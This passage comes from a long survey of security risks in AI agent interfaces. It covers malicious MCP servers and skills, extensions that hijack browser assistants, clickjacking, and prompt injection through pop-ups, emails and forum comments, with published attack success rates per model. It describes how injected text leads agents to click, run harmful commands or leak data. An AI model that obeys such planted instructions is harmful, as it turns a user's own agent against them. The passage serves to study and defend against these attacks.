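Attackers took longer. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that a new version of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as advertised. The report came about ten months after MCP's release and less than six months after Invariant's article. The author had changed the server's code and didn't need to deceive the model, so a fingerprint of the tool descriptions alone might not have revealed the change.

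### How often models obey malicious tools

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, measured how often attacks succeed once a user has connected a malicious server. They tested agents with ten language models on 65 ordinary tasks, adding malicious tools to create 2,000 test cases across 12 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 40 percent of the time on average.

Instructions hidden in a tool's description succeeded in 20 percent of cases on average, but the rate varied widely by model. Llama 3.3 70B never followed them, while Claude 4 Sonnet did in 67 percent of cases. The most successful attack, at 76.5 percent, was a tool that requested information it didn't need, but it isn't necessarily the most harmful. Zhang and colleagues give the language model's name as an example of such information, which is far less useful to a thief than a password.

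GPT-5 followed an attacker's instructions in 0.3 percent of cases when they appeared in tool output disguised as a user message, but in 49 percent of cases when they appeared in tool descriptions. The test software placed these descriptions in the system prompt, where developers normally write their own instructions. A model trained to prioritize the system prompt may also prioritize an attacker's text there.

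Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 fits that pattern poorly, since it completed 84 percent of the tasks but was slightly less vulnerable than average. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

The researchers also tested a defense, a second model trained to recognize risky tool use. It lowered the attacks' average success rate from 40 to 29 percent, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 56.5 to 49 percent.

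### Malicious skills in public registries

An attacker can use either a skill's instructions or its code. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and by January 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues had collected 98,380 of them from two community registries for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches in isolated environments with fake credentials as bait, and examined 762 by hand. They confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single attacker who impersonated well-known brands had made 54 percent of those.

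Malicious skills reached the registries within about three months of the format's release, compared with 22 months for the first Android malware and ten for the malicious email server. This is consistent with attackers getting faster, but the intervals aren't fully comparable, because researchers were already scanning skill registries in the first months, whereas early Android malware may have gone unnoticed. A malicious listing also shows only that someone tried to attack users, and Liu and colleagues didn't count victims.

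Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry for the personal agent OpenClaw, vary widely. The security firm Snyk confirmed 76 among 3,984 skills. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that one campaign had planted more than 800, or about 20 percent of the registry, which implies a total of roughly 4,000. Another security firm, Antiy, counted 1,184 skills in a coordinated campaign. The difference is probably due in part to method, since Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) includes only cases its researchers confirmed by hand, and they hadn't had time to check every skill their software flagged.

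Two other scans covered more registries. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 from seven registries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills that hid harmful behavior behind useful functions, although people reviewed only a sample of those its software flagged.

| Source | Where | Add-ons examined | Malicious | Share |
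|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Official Android store, 2011 | 153,002 | 32 | 0.02% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four alternative Android stores, 2011 | 51,038 | 179 | 0.35% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two skill registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven skill registries, 2026 | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | Three skill marketplaces, 2026 | 134,934 | At least 82 | At least 0.06% |
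| Snyk's *Technical Report* | ClawHub, 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |

All of these figures are minimums, and the researchers used different methods, so small differences mean little. The larger skill collections look more like Android's alternative app stores of 2011 than its official store. ClawHub was considerably worse by any of the three counts.

Removal has been uneven. The registries took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. All 400 skills identified in *MalSkills* had been reported but were still awaiting confirmation from the platforms, and some of Snyk's cases were still active when it published. Snyk also observed attackers republishing the same skill under new names or accounts, so a registry that removes only the reported listing may have to remove the same skill again.

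### Old malware in a new format

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources for *MalSkillBench*. Two accounts had uploaded 81 percent of them, mostly for one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. As with Android malware, a few attackers account for most of the samples.

In 86 percent of the skills, the attacker listed a trustworthy-looking program as a prerequisite and got the agent to install it, so the skill itself didn't have to contain the malware, much as in the Android update attacks. On Android, only a minority of attacks used that technique, mainly in later families, but with skills it was dominant within months.

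Guo and colleagues also compared a fake calculator skill with a malicious Python package. Both contained functionally identical code for giving an attacker remote control of the computer, differing only in the address it connected to. Classified by cause, most of these attacks belong to the established class of malicious software packages. A few were less familiar because they targeted the agent's own controls, such as its identity or how it ranks instructions, instead of the computer it ran on.

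Prompt injection was nearly absent from the 703 skills, although security researchers have written about it often. Criminals may have found ordinary malware easier. Collections of known malicious skills may also underrepresent prompt injection, because scanners are better at finding malicious code than malicious instructions. The strongest skill scanner that Guo and colleagues tested caught 98 percent of their test cases with malicious code but did far worse on those with malicious instructions. Liu and colleagues, who used a language model to read the instructions, did find a distinct group of skills designed to manipulate the agent.

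### Why scanning alone doesn't work

Hu and colleagues tested scanners on 1,300 small malicious tools and on 5,727 real tools to which they had added malicious code. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, missed all the small tools. For each type of harm, it also missed at least 98 percent of the altered tools it checked. Antivirus programs largely look for known malware, and these samples were new.

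The researchers then combined VirusTotal with two general code scanners and three made for agent tools, counting a tool as malicious if any of the six flagged it. The combination missed 0.5 to 21.5 percent of the altered tools, depending on the type of harm. It also flagged about two-thirds of the 1,147 harmless software projects in the test.

If a registry held 100,000 add-ons and 160 were malicious, roughly the rate Liu and colleagues found, the combined scanner would wrongly flag more than 60,000. The registry would then have to ignore most warnings or block most of its honest developers.

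Liu and colleagues got much better results by running suspicious skills and having people review what they did. They needed 762 manual reviews for 98,380 skills. SkillsMP, one of the registries they studied, later grew to more than 1.6 million skills. At the same ratio, that would require about 12,000 reviews, which a large company could afford more easily than a community site. An attacker might also design a skill to do nothing harmful during the test.

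### Browser extensions that take over agents

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (September 16, 2026) described an attack called BragJack. Researchers at Forever Security showed that one browser extension could take over the AI features of five products: Chrome with Gemini, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

In each product, the assistant's browser component accepts commands from one trusted website run by the vendor. The extension changed that website's page in the user's browser and sent its own commands through it. This required only two common permissions, one to change web pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to alter network traffic. The extension could control the agent in every product except Chrome. In Chrome and Comet it could read files on the computer, and in Chrome it could also turn on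 the camera and microphone.

Forever Security demonstrated the attack but had not seen it used against real victims. It requires the attacker's extension to be already running in the browser. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome had no CVE entries, so a count of CVE entries would include only two of the five.

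As in Manifold's July attack on Claude's extension, the agent accepts a request because of the page it comes from. The extension's permissions were also old, but the ability to change a web page became much more dangerous once browser makers let web pages command an agent. Designers can look for this before release by asking what existing add-ons will be able to reach through the new interface. The problem recurred in November, when The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported that extensions could approve prompts and run code through another Claude product.

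Needing a victim to install an extension is a weak barrier for attackers, because criminals have overcome it many times. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) reports that Koi found a Chrome extension with more than six million users that collected their conversations with ten AI models. Koi also described a group called ShadyPanda that published legitimate extensions over seven years and built a following before it made the extensions malicious.

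Store approval gave little protection. CyberInsider's *Malicious Chrome extensions with 900000 users steal AI chats* reports that several VPN extensions that had captured AI chats since July 2025 carried the store's "Featured" label and had more than eight million downloads between them.

### Controls in app stores and agent registries

Phone makers developed several controls that most agent registries lack.

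| Point of failure | Phone app stores | Agent registries |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Apple reviews apps before listing them; Google announced automatic scanning in 2012 | The two registries Liu and colleagues studied didn't vet skills; some others say they do |
| Installation | Each app has its own permissions | A skill usually runs with all of the user's permissions |
| Update | On Android, a new version needs the same developer's signature | An MCP server's owner can change a tool after approval |
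| After discovery | Google can remove an app from phones remotely | A registry can remove a listing, but installed copies remain |

Registries' claims that they vet skills deserve some caution. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 came from three registries that advertised security checks. Those checks may have kept out many others, but the study can't show how many.

Signatures would help against an impostor who tries to replace someone else's tool, but not against an author who turns malicious, as happened with postmark-mcp and ShadyPanda. Separate permissions look more useful because they limit the damage no matter which check failed. If Ana's scheduling add-on could reach only her calendar, its author couldn't use it to read her saved passwords, even after a malicious update.

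Agent makers can limit what an add-on's code can do by running it in a restricted environment. A skill's written instructions are harder to limit because the agent carries them out with its own permissions. The software would have to narrow those permissions whenever a skill is in use, much as Felt and colleagues did for Android apps. But users often install a skill to combine tools such as calendar and email, and narrower permissions could prevent that.

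## Deceptive screens, from clickjacking to desktop control

When a user approves a payment or grants a permission, they rely on the screen to show what their click will do. An attacker who controls part of the screen can get them to approve something else. Agents that control a desktop also choose their clicks by looking at the screen, but different things mislead them than mislead people.

### Clickjacking on the web

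In clickjacking, a hostile web page loads another site's page in an invisible frame and lays it over one of its own buttons. When a visitor tries to press the button, her click goes to the framed site, where she may be logged in. An attacker can also leave the frame visible and cover only parts of it. In an example from Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part VII*, a hostile page frames a shop with one-click purchases and covers the shop's picture of a laptop with a picture of a cat, so a visitor who clicks buys the laptop.

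The one-time codes that stop cross-site request forgery don't prevent clickjacking, because the visitor clicks on the shop's own page, which sends the right code. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent it either, because no script reads another site's data.

In 2002, Jesse Ruderman warned Mozilla browser developers, in *iframe content background defaults to transparent*, that any page could show another site in a frame and add its own content to it. They replied that a page could already cover a frame with other content, so transparency added no new risk. They also didn't want to forbid covering frames, because many sites had menus that dropped down over framed ads. Ruderman objected that a click in an Amazon frame could spend the user's money, and he wanted the default changed before websites came to depend on transparency. The developers closed his report as invalid.

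A clickjacker can place a decoy under a frame, as long as the user can see it through the frame. The user tries to click the decoy, and the frame receives the click. One developer argued that content under a frame was much less dangerous than content over it, because clicks never reach what lies underneath, but the attack works without the click reaching the decoy.

In April 2006, Mozilla fixed a bug that made some Firefox windows translucent, and warned that a cleverly designed game could get users to operate browser controls they couldn't see (Mozilla, 2006). The fix did not change how transparent frames worked.

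Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman named clickjacking in 2008. They withdrew a September conference talk on it at Adobe's request, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure of Major New Web 'Clickjacking' Threat Gets Deferred* (2008). One of their examples exploited a previously unknown flaw in an Adobe product. On October 7, another researcher published a demonstration that took control of a visitor's webcam, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe releases Flash Player workaround to defend against clickjacking attack* (2008). In CGISecurity's *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008), Grossman said he had recently heard that browser makers had known about the technique since 2002.

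Price's *Birth of a Security Feature* describes how Microsoft's engineers first tried to stop clickjacking with a tool that blocked each click for five seconds while it showed the user where the click would really go. They rejected it as too great a burden for a fairly narrow attack. In January 2009, about four months after the canceled talk, they introduced X-Frame-Options, a header that a website sends with a page to tell the browser not to display that page in a frame. Publicity seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the problem, since Mozilla's developers had had a description of it for more than six years.

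The header protects only the sites that send it, and Hansen doubted that it would do much good, Computerworld's *Researcher* reported. Balduzzi, Egele and colleagues (2010), in *A Solution for the Automated Detection of Clickjacking Attacks*, checked 9,038 popular pages and found one that used the header. Another 352 used older scripts that try to break out of a frame, but attackers can sometimes disable these scripts. The header also can't protect Facebook's Like button, which has to appear in frames on other people's sites.

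### Why criminals made little use of it

Grossman told CGISecurity that criminals usually adopt a new web attack 12 to 18 months after its disclosure if they can make enough money from it. He added that they were already invested in techniques such as SQL injection and would continue until those techniques stopped working.

The second remark proved the better guide. Balduzzi and colleagues had software visit more than a million web pages, including many from lists of malicious sites, and click on everything clickable. They found two real clickjacking attacks, both of them examples that people had posted on security websites. The researchers knew of only one large attack on the public, in which a page tricked Twitter users into posting a link to it. They reported that Grossman by then expected clickjacking to take another five or six years to become a real problem.

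In their 2012 paper *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues still knew of only two widespread kinds of clickjacking attack, the one on Twitter and a similar one that collected Facebook likes. Both brought the attacker traffic and followers rather than money from bank accounts.

Huang and colleagues tested new clickjacking variants on 2,064 people recruited online. One variant revealed the identity of visitors who thought they were browsing anonymously, and it worked 98 percent of the time. Another gave a website access to the visitor's private data and email 47 percent of the time, and a third turned on the webcam 43 percent of the time. An analyst who predicted clickjacking crime from such success rates alone would have expected far more than there was.

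### Overlays on phones

Android lets an app with the right permission draw on top of other apps, for instance to show a floating chat window. A malicious app can use this to cover a permission screen with something harmless-looking, leaving only the button exposed.

*Cloak and Dagger*, a 2017 paper by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, combined that permission with a second one, for accessibility services, which help people with disabilities by reading the screen and pressing buttons for them. At the time, Android automatically granted the overlay permission to apps from Google's store, so users never had to approve it. The permission was also common enough to attract little suspicion. Fratantonio and colleagues counted it in 454 of 4,455 top apps, according to their conference slides.

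The researchers asked 20 people to use a test app and then log in to Facebook with an account made for the study. The app already had the overlay permission and used it to trick participants into granting the accessibility permission, which let it take over the phone. None of the 20 suspected an attack. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but the result suggests users rarely notice such an attack while it happens.

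Three years later, in *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020) got 95 percent of participants on mobile browsers and 72 percent on desktop browsers to unintentionally grant a website permissions. The trick still worked on 47 percent on a desktop browser with a protection against it.

A malicious accessibility service can do much the same things as a computer-use agent, since both can read the screen and press buttons. But an attacker has to trick a phone user into granting this access, whereas people give it to an agent on purpose, so the attacker only has to influence what the agent sees.

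### A screenshot as untrusted input

The operating system tracks which program owns each window, and the browser tracks which site owns each frame. The screenshots a computer-use agent works from contain none of this information. A system warning, an ad and Ana's own document reach the model as parts of one picture, and the model has to infer the source of each from its appearance.

An attacker therefore doesn't need access to Ana's computer. They can buy an ad, send her an email or post a comment on a page her agent will visit. If a chat notification appears in the corner while the agent is checking her calendar, the notification's text will be in the agent's next screenshot.

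Anthropic warned of prompt injection when it released computer use, and Martin published his demonstration two days later. The first controlled study followed in November 2024 and included the model that Anthropic released with the feature.

### Pop-ups that agents click

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to two sets of test tasks, one on a desktop and one on imitation websites. Each pop-up showed a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at a certain position and a button marked "OK." When a pop-up was on the screen, agents clicked it 86 percent of the time, averaged across five models. With pop-ups present, agents completed at most 10 percent of the desktop tasks, even though the researchers had picked easy ones.

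Those figures are for an attacker who knows what the user asked for, which an advertiser normally wouldn't. When the researchers had a model guess the request from the rest of the screen, the rate for GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots fell from 93 to 54 percent. On the imitation websites, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 62 to 8 percent. A fake virus alert doesn't depend on the request, and GPT-4 Turbo clicked it 90 percent of the time. Labeling the pop-up as an advertisement lowered the rate only to 67 percent.

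GPT-4 Turbo clicked 11 percent of the time when a pop-up said "click here" without giving a position, because it had trouble finding where to click. Newer agents are much better at locating buttons, so this weakness is less likely to protect them.

### Messages that agents obey

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) traced the attack to its consequences, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. The researchers built 306 test pages. The attacker's instructions appeared in pop-ups on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in messages or emails on imitations of a messaging service and an email service. The researchers note that people would usually spot such attacks, but they assumed the user had handed the task to the agent and wasn't watching.

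Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running on Anthropic's computer-use software, carried out the whole attack in 17 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the site. In Browser Use, an open-source agent without comparable safeguards, the same model did so in 97 to 100 percent of cases on the three sites with pop-ups. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's safeguards for the difference, which may be right for pop-ups. On the messaging site, however, the attack succeeded more often with the safeguards (46 percent) than without them (17 percent). The comparison is also rough because the two agents faced partly different test cases.

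Gemini 2.5 Pro began to follow the attacker's instructions in 97 percent of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17 percent when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something fits in with writing replies, so Ana's request to answer the supplier is the riskier kind. Warning the agents about such attacks in their standing instructions had no consistent effect.

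### Results for newer models

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to writing text where any user can, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. They considered it unrealistic to let the attacker control pop-ups or page layout. The user asked the agent to find instructions online, such as those for installing a program, and follow them on the computer. The attacker's text presented a harmful command as a necessary step.

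The researchers combined nine ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals and four variations in wording, for 864 tests. They placed each agent directly on the page with the attacker's text and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Attacks succeeded in 66 percent of tests against GPT-4o, 43 percent against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8 percent against OpenAI's Operator. The success rate against Operator rose to 31 percent when the researchers approved all its confirmation requests, as an inattentive user might.

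The researchers then chose 50 of the most successful attacks and made the agents navigate to the page on their own. They later added newer models to this test, up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent failed to reach the text or finish the attack | Agent recognized the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with every request approved | 21 of 50 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 22 | 0 |
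| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

In most of the remaining cases, the agent ignored the text or stopped abruptly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided harm mainly by getting lost or failing to complete the attacker's task. Opus 4.5 rarely failed in those ways, so the attack success rate was much higher, at 83 percent. Opus 4.6 never failed in those ways, and the rate fell to 50 percent only because it recognized half of the attacks. The researchers selected the 50 attacks for their success, so these rates are higher than they would be for typical attacks. Anthropic has since released newer models.

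The 83 percent for Opus 4.5 is far higher than the roughly 1 percent Anthropic reported for the same model in its browser extension. The extension has its own safeguards, and Anthropic used different attacks. The type of task probably matters too. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the user tells the agent to follow instructions written by strangers, so the agent can't ignore all instructions it finds online. It has to judge which ones belong to the installation, and a harmful command can look much like a legitimate one.

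### What carries over from people to agents

Clickjacking in its original form should work on an agent that uses only screenshots, because a transparent frame is as invisible in a screenshot as it is to a person. The header that blocks framing should protect both agents and people, since the browser won't display the page inside a frame, whoever is clicking.

Timing attacks may work better on agents than on people. Huang and colleagues explain that people need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so an attacker can swap one button for another just before the click. An agent decides from a screenshot that may be several seconds old, which gives the attacker more time. Fake cursors, which Huang and colleagues used to turn on webcams, probably matter less, because an agent typically clicks by giving coordinates and doesn't have to follow a cursor.

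The biggest difference is that an attacker doesn't have to hide anything from an agent. Most people have learned to ignore pop-ups, and few would run a command just because they read it in a forum comment. An agent may also act on text that a person skimming the page would overlook. In Cao and colleagues' tests, instructions in the last email of an inbox were about as dangerous as those in the first. Designers who relied on the history of clickjacking would have looked for concealed buttons and frames. The history of prompt injection was a better guide, because most of these attacks are prompt injections that reach the agent through the screen.

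Clickjacking showed that human approval has limits too. With its checks working, Operator let through 10 percent of the 50 selected attacks, compared with 42 percent when the researchers approved everything. But Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever Operator asked the user about it, which assumes that the user always notices the problem and refuses. Cao and colleagues suggest having the operating system distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and demand extra verification before an agent deletes files. The verification request would have to appear somewhere that neither the agent nor a web page can click or cover, such as the user's phone.

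## What statistical forecasts of vulnerabilities can predict

An interface's design often reveals which class of attack will reach it, but not when or how often. Statisticians instead project future counts of vulnerabilities from past ones, usually without asking what causes any particular flaw.

### Yearly totals

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, publishes forecasts of how many entries the CVE catalog will gain each year. Forecasters fit a time-series model to the number of entries published in past periods. The model typically estimates a general level, a trend and the size of the random variation. They extend the level and trend to get a central estimate, and use the random variation to set a range around it.

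FIRST predicted 45,505 new CVE entries for 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000 (DRJ, *FIRST Releases Vulnerability Forecast for 2025, Predicting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, 2025). The actual total was 48,175 by Jericho's count in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026), so the forecast was about 5.5 percent too low. FIRST put its error at 7.48 percent, probably because it counted or averaged differently. Repeating the 2024 total would have given a forecast about 15 percent too low, so the model was a real improvement.

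The forecast for 2026 was much less accurate. FIRST predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30,012 to 117,673 (DRJ, *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, 2026). The total had passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). A week later, Jørgenrud described that total as more than double the 2025 figure (*Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*, 2026).

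| Year | Central forecast | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000 to 50,000 | 48,175 |
| 2026 | 59,427 | 30,012 to 117,673 | More than 100,000 by November 18 |

The total was still inside the interval in November, but only because FIRST had made the interval so wide. The top of the range was 1.2 times the bottom in 2025 and almost four times the bottom in 2026. FIRST had switched to a model designed to show the spread of possible outcomes rather than to give the most accurate single estimate. This was sensible in hindsight, but a security team can't do much with a forecast that ranges from 30,000 to 118,000 entries.

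In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) counted 20,293 entries from January through April and put this 46 percent above FIRST's forecast. However, he based the comparison on a yearly figure of 43,757 instead of the median FIRST had announced. At the January to April rate, the full year would bring about 60,900 entries, so the announced median was almost exactly on track at the end of April.

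Monthly disclosures then more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google counts reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*. Gamblin's new model, fitted to daily counts from January 2020 through April 2026, had projected 5,499 entries for August and 65,632 for the year. By late September the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 67,000, already above the model's full-year projection, and experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. The catalog passed 96,000 with more than six weeks left in the year.

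### What the totals count

Gamblin attributed most of the growth in early 2026 to record-keeping. GitHub had published many security advisories under its own numbering and was now also giving them CVE numbers. Its CVE entries rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Entries from VulnCheck, a company that assigns numbers to vulnerabilities nobody else has claimed, rose from 26 to 837, but neither increase means that software had become less secure.

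AI explains more of the later growth. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover vulnerabilities and which types they find. A model fitted to the counts of earlier years could not have predicted either GitHub's decision or the effect of new AI systems.

Even a perfect forecast of the total would be a poor guide to harm. Gamblin classified an entry as needing prompt action if it appeared in KEV, the US catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, or if a widely used scoring system gave it more than a 10 percent chance of exploitation. He expected fewer than 1 percent of the new entries from GitHub and VulnCheck to qualify. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January through August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the yearly number would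 rise by about two-thirds, which is less than the growth of the catalog.

The yearly totals also don't show when people found the flaws. Jericho points out that MITRE and the US National Vulnerability Database don't track disclosure dates, and that a CVE number's year doesn't have to match the year of disclosure. An analyst who used the catalog to measure how soon flaws were found in a new interface would sometimes be measuring how soon they were submitted to the catalog.

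### Forecasts for a single product

A company that runs one browser or operating system needs to know how many flaws to expect in that product. In *Forecasting IT Security Vulnerabilities* (2020), Yasasin and colleagues tested several standard forecasting methods on past vulnerability counts for operating systems, browsers and office software.

Some of the methods were forms of exponential smoothing, which averages past counts and gives recent months more weight. Another was Croston's method, which warehouses use to forecast demand for spare parts that customers rarely order. It estimates the time between events separately from the number that occur at once, so it suits a product with many months of zero vulnerabilities. Others were ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors, and a neural network.

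No method was best for every product. The researchers measured errors in numbers of vulnerabilities instead of percentages, since a percentage error is undefined for a month with no reported vulnerabilities. A forecast that is off by an average of two vulnerabilities a month might be fine for a browser that has 20 a month but useless for an office program that has one.

New agent products are harder to forecast than any of these because they have little history. OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to shut down less than ten months after launch, which would leave a forecaster with at most ten monthly vulnerability counts. The forecaster could add counts from Atlas's successors, but the forecast would then assume that the products had similar flaws.

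### The S-shaped curve

Vulnerability discovery models are meant to describe how a product's known vulnerabilities accumulate over its whole life. In 2005, Alhazmi and Malaiya, computer scientists at Colorado State University, proposed one in which the total follows an S-shaped curve. They fitted it to several versions of Windows and Red Hat Linux.

Their model assumes that the rate of discovery depends on two things. As people use and study a product more, they get better at finding its flaws, which speeds up discovery. But each flaw they find leaves one fewer to find, which slows it down. If N is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, then

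dN/dt = A × N × (B − N)

Here t is the time since release, B is the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find, and A sets the speed of discovery. N stands in for growing use and familiarity, and B − N is the number still to be found. Solving the equation gives

N(t) = B / (B × C × e^(−A × B × t) + 1)

The constant C depends on how many vulnerabilities people know of at the start. The curve rises slowly at first, is steepest when people have found half of the vulnerabilities, and flattens as N approaches B. The model uses the dates of the vulnerabilities found so far to predict the rest of the curve.

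The model's weakness is that B is very hard to estimate from early data. The table compares two made-up products, one with 100 vulnerabilities to find and the other with 200. Both have C = 0.5 and A × B = 0.1 per month.

| Months after release | Found, if B is 100 | Found, if B is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 18 | 20 |
| 36 | 42 | 54 |
| 60 | 89 | 160 |

After a year the two products look the same. An analyst could tell them apart only once discovery in the first product had begun to slow, and by then most of its owners would have been through the busiest period. Massacci and Nguyen compared discovery models on web browsers in 2014 and found that a straight line was the best choice for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and that S-shaped models did better only later.

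The model also assumes that B stays fixed, which suits a product whose code rarely changes. Agent tools change constantly, as PromptArmor's tracking of connectors showed, and each change can add new flaws.

### The honeymoon effect

The slow start of the curve also appears in vulnerability records. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined up to a decade of vulnerability data for popular operating systems, servers and desktop programs. They compared the time from a version's release to its first reported vulnerability with the time between later reports. For most releases, the wait from release to the first report was longer than the wait from the first report to the second. They called this initial quiet period the honeymoon. If the rate of discovery depended only on the quality of the code, the first flaws should be found fastest, because the easiest ones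 are still there to find.

"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" concluded that the time between a product's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the system. Attackers first have to learn how a new product works, but can then find further flaws more quickly. Code carried over from earlier versions contributed many of the vulnerabilities because attackers already knew it, even though people had had years to find its flaws.

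Designers of agent interfaces therefore shouldn't treat a quiet first few months as evidence of safety, or count on having a honeymoon at all. The effect depends on attackers being unfamiliar with the software, and an attacker who already knows prompt injection has little to learn about a new interface that reads outside text. The demonstration against Claude's computer use feature came two days after release, whereas researchers took about three years to demonstrate side-channel leaks between customers in Amazon's cloud. But Clark and colleagues measured when people reported flaws, so their result doesn't show how long criminals wait before attacking.

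### How the mix of flaws changed

Predicting attack classes requires data on the types of vulnerability rather than the total. MITRE sorted 18,809 CVE entries from 2001 to 2006 by type. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold, ranked first every year until 2005, when cross-site scripting and SQL injection overtook them. By 2006, buffer overflows were fourth.

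| Type of flaw | All entries, 2001 | All entries, 2006 | Operating-system advisories, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2.2% | 18.5% | 4.2% |
| SQL injection | 0.4% | 13.6% | 1.6% |
| PHP remote file inclusion | 0.1% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Buffer overflow | 19.5% | 7.8% | 16.1% |
| Integer overflow | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

PHP remote file inclusion lets an attacker make a website written in PHP load and run the attacker's code. An integer overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space the program set aside for it.

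Web flaws added to the older ones rather than replacing them. The number of buffer overflows in the catalog nearly doubled, from 279 in 2001 to 541 in 2006, but their share fell because the whole catalog grew almost fivefold. An analyst who looked only at shares could have wrongly concluded that programmers were getting rid of buffer overflows.

MITRE attributed the rise of web flaws largely to beginners testing free web programs. Beginners could check for cross-site scripting and SQL injection with a few characters of input, and they had plenty of programs to test, many of them written by inexperienced developers and used by almost nobody. Cross-site scripting was also hard to prevent completely, because developers could make a mistake in every place where a program accepted input.

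The figures for operating-system advisories support that explanation. These advisories cover widely used software that expert researchers study, and buffer overflows were still the most common type in 2006. Integer overflows, a minor type in the catalog as a whole, were second, and MITRE suggested this was because the experts had become interested in them. But more than a quarter of the advisories that year gave too little detail to classify, which makes the ranking less certain.

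PHP remote file inclusion shows how badly a projection by type can fail. The catalog had 36 entries of this type in 2004 and 96 in 2005. At that rate of growth, there would have been about 256 in 2006, but there were 913. MITRE linked the jump to criminals who used the flaw to take over web servers and combine them into botnets. The type already had a name and five years of data, but the data contained no sign of the criminals' new interest.

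### Why another study found almost no change

Gueye and Mell (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape*. They examined 118,173 vulnerabilities from 2005 to 2019 and called the landscape "almost static."

Gueye and Mell studied vulnerabilities using CVSS, a standard system for rating severity. It records features such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is and whether the attacker has to log in first. Year after year, attackers could exploit most of the flaws over a network, without much difficulty and without logging in.

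A buffer overflow in a web server and an SQL injection flaw in a shop's search page can have the same values for all three features, so one type could entirely replace the other without changing these statistics. A prompt injection flaw in Ana's email agent would probably have those values too, since a stranger can exploit it with one email. The datasets also cover different periods. MITRE's covers the years in which web flaws rose, while Gueye and Mell's begins in 2005, when those flaws had already overtaken buffer overflows.

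Both results can be right because the causes of vulnerabilities changed a great deal while the conditions for exploiting them changed little. Gueye and Mell also suggested that people were still finding the same vulnerabilities, but their data can't establish that because CVSS doesn't record causes. The stability of the exploitation conditions is still useful to interface designers, because it suggests that strangers will probably also be able to exploit a new class of vulnerability remotely and without an account.

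Types of weakness remain difficult to forecast from the CVE catalog because organizations that publish entries don't have to state the type, and many leave it out. Gamblin cited this gap to SC Media when explaining why forecasts of types and severity are unreliable. If a large publisher began to fill in that field, several types would appear to become more common at once.

### A machine-learning forecast of threats

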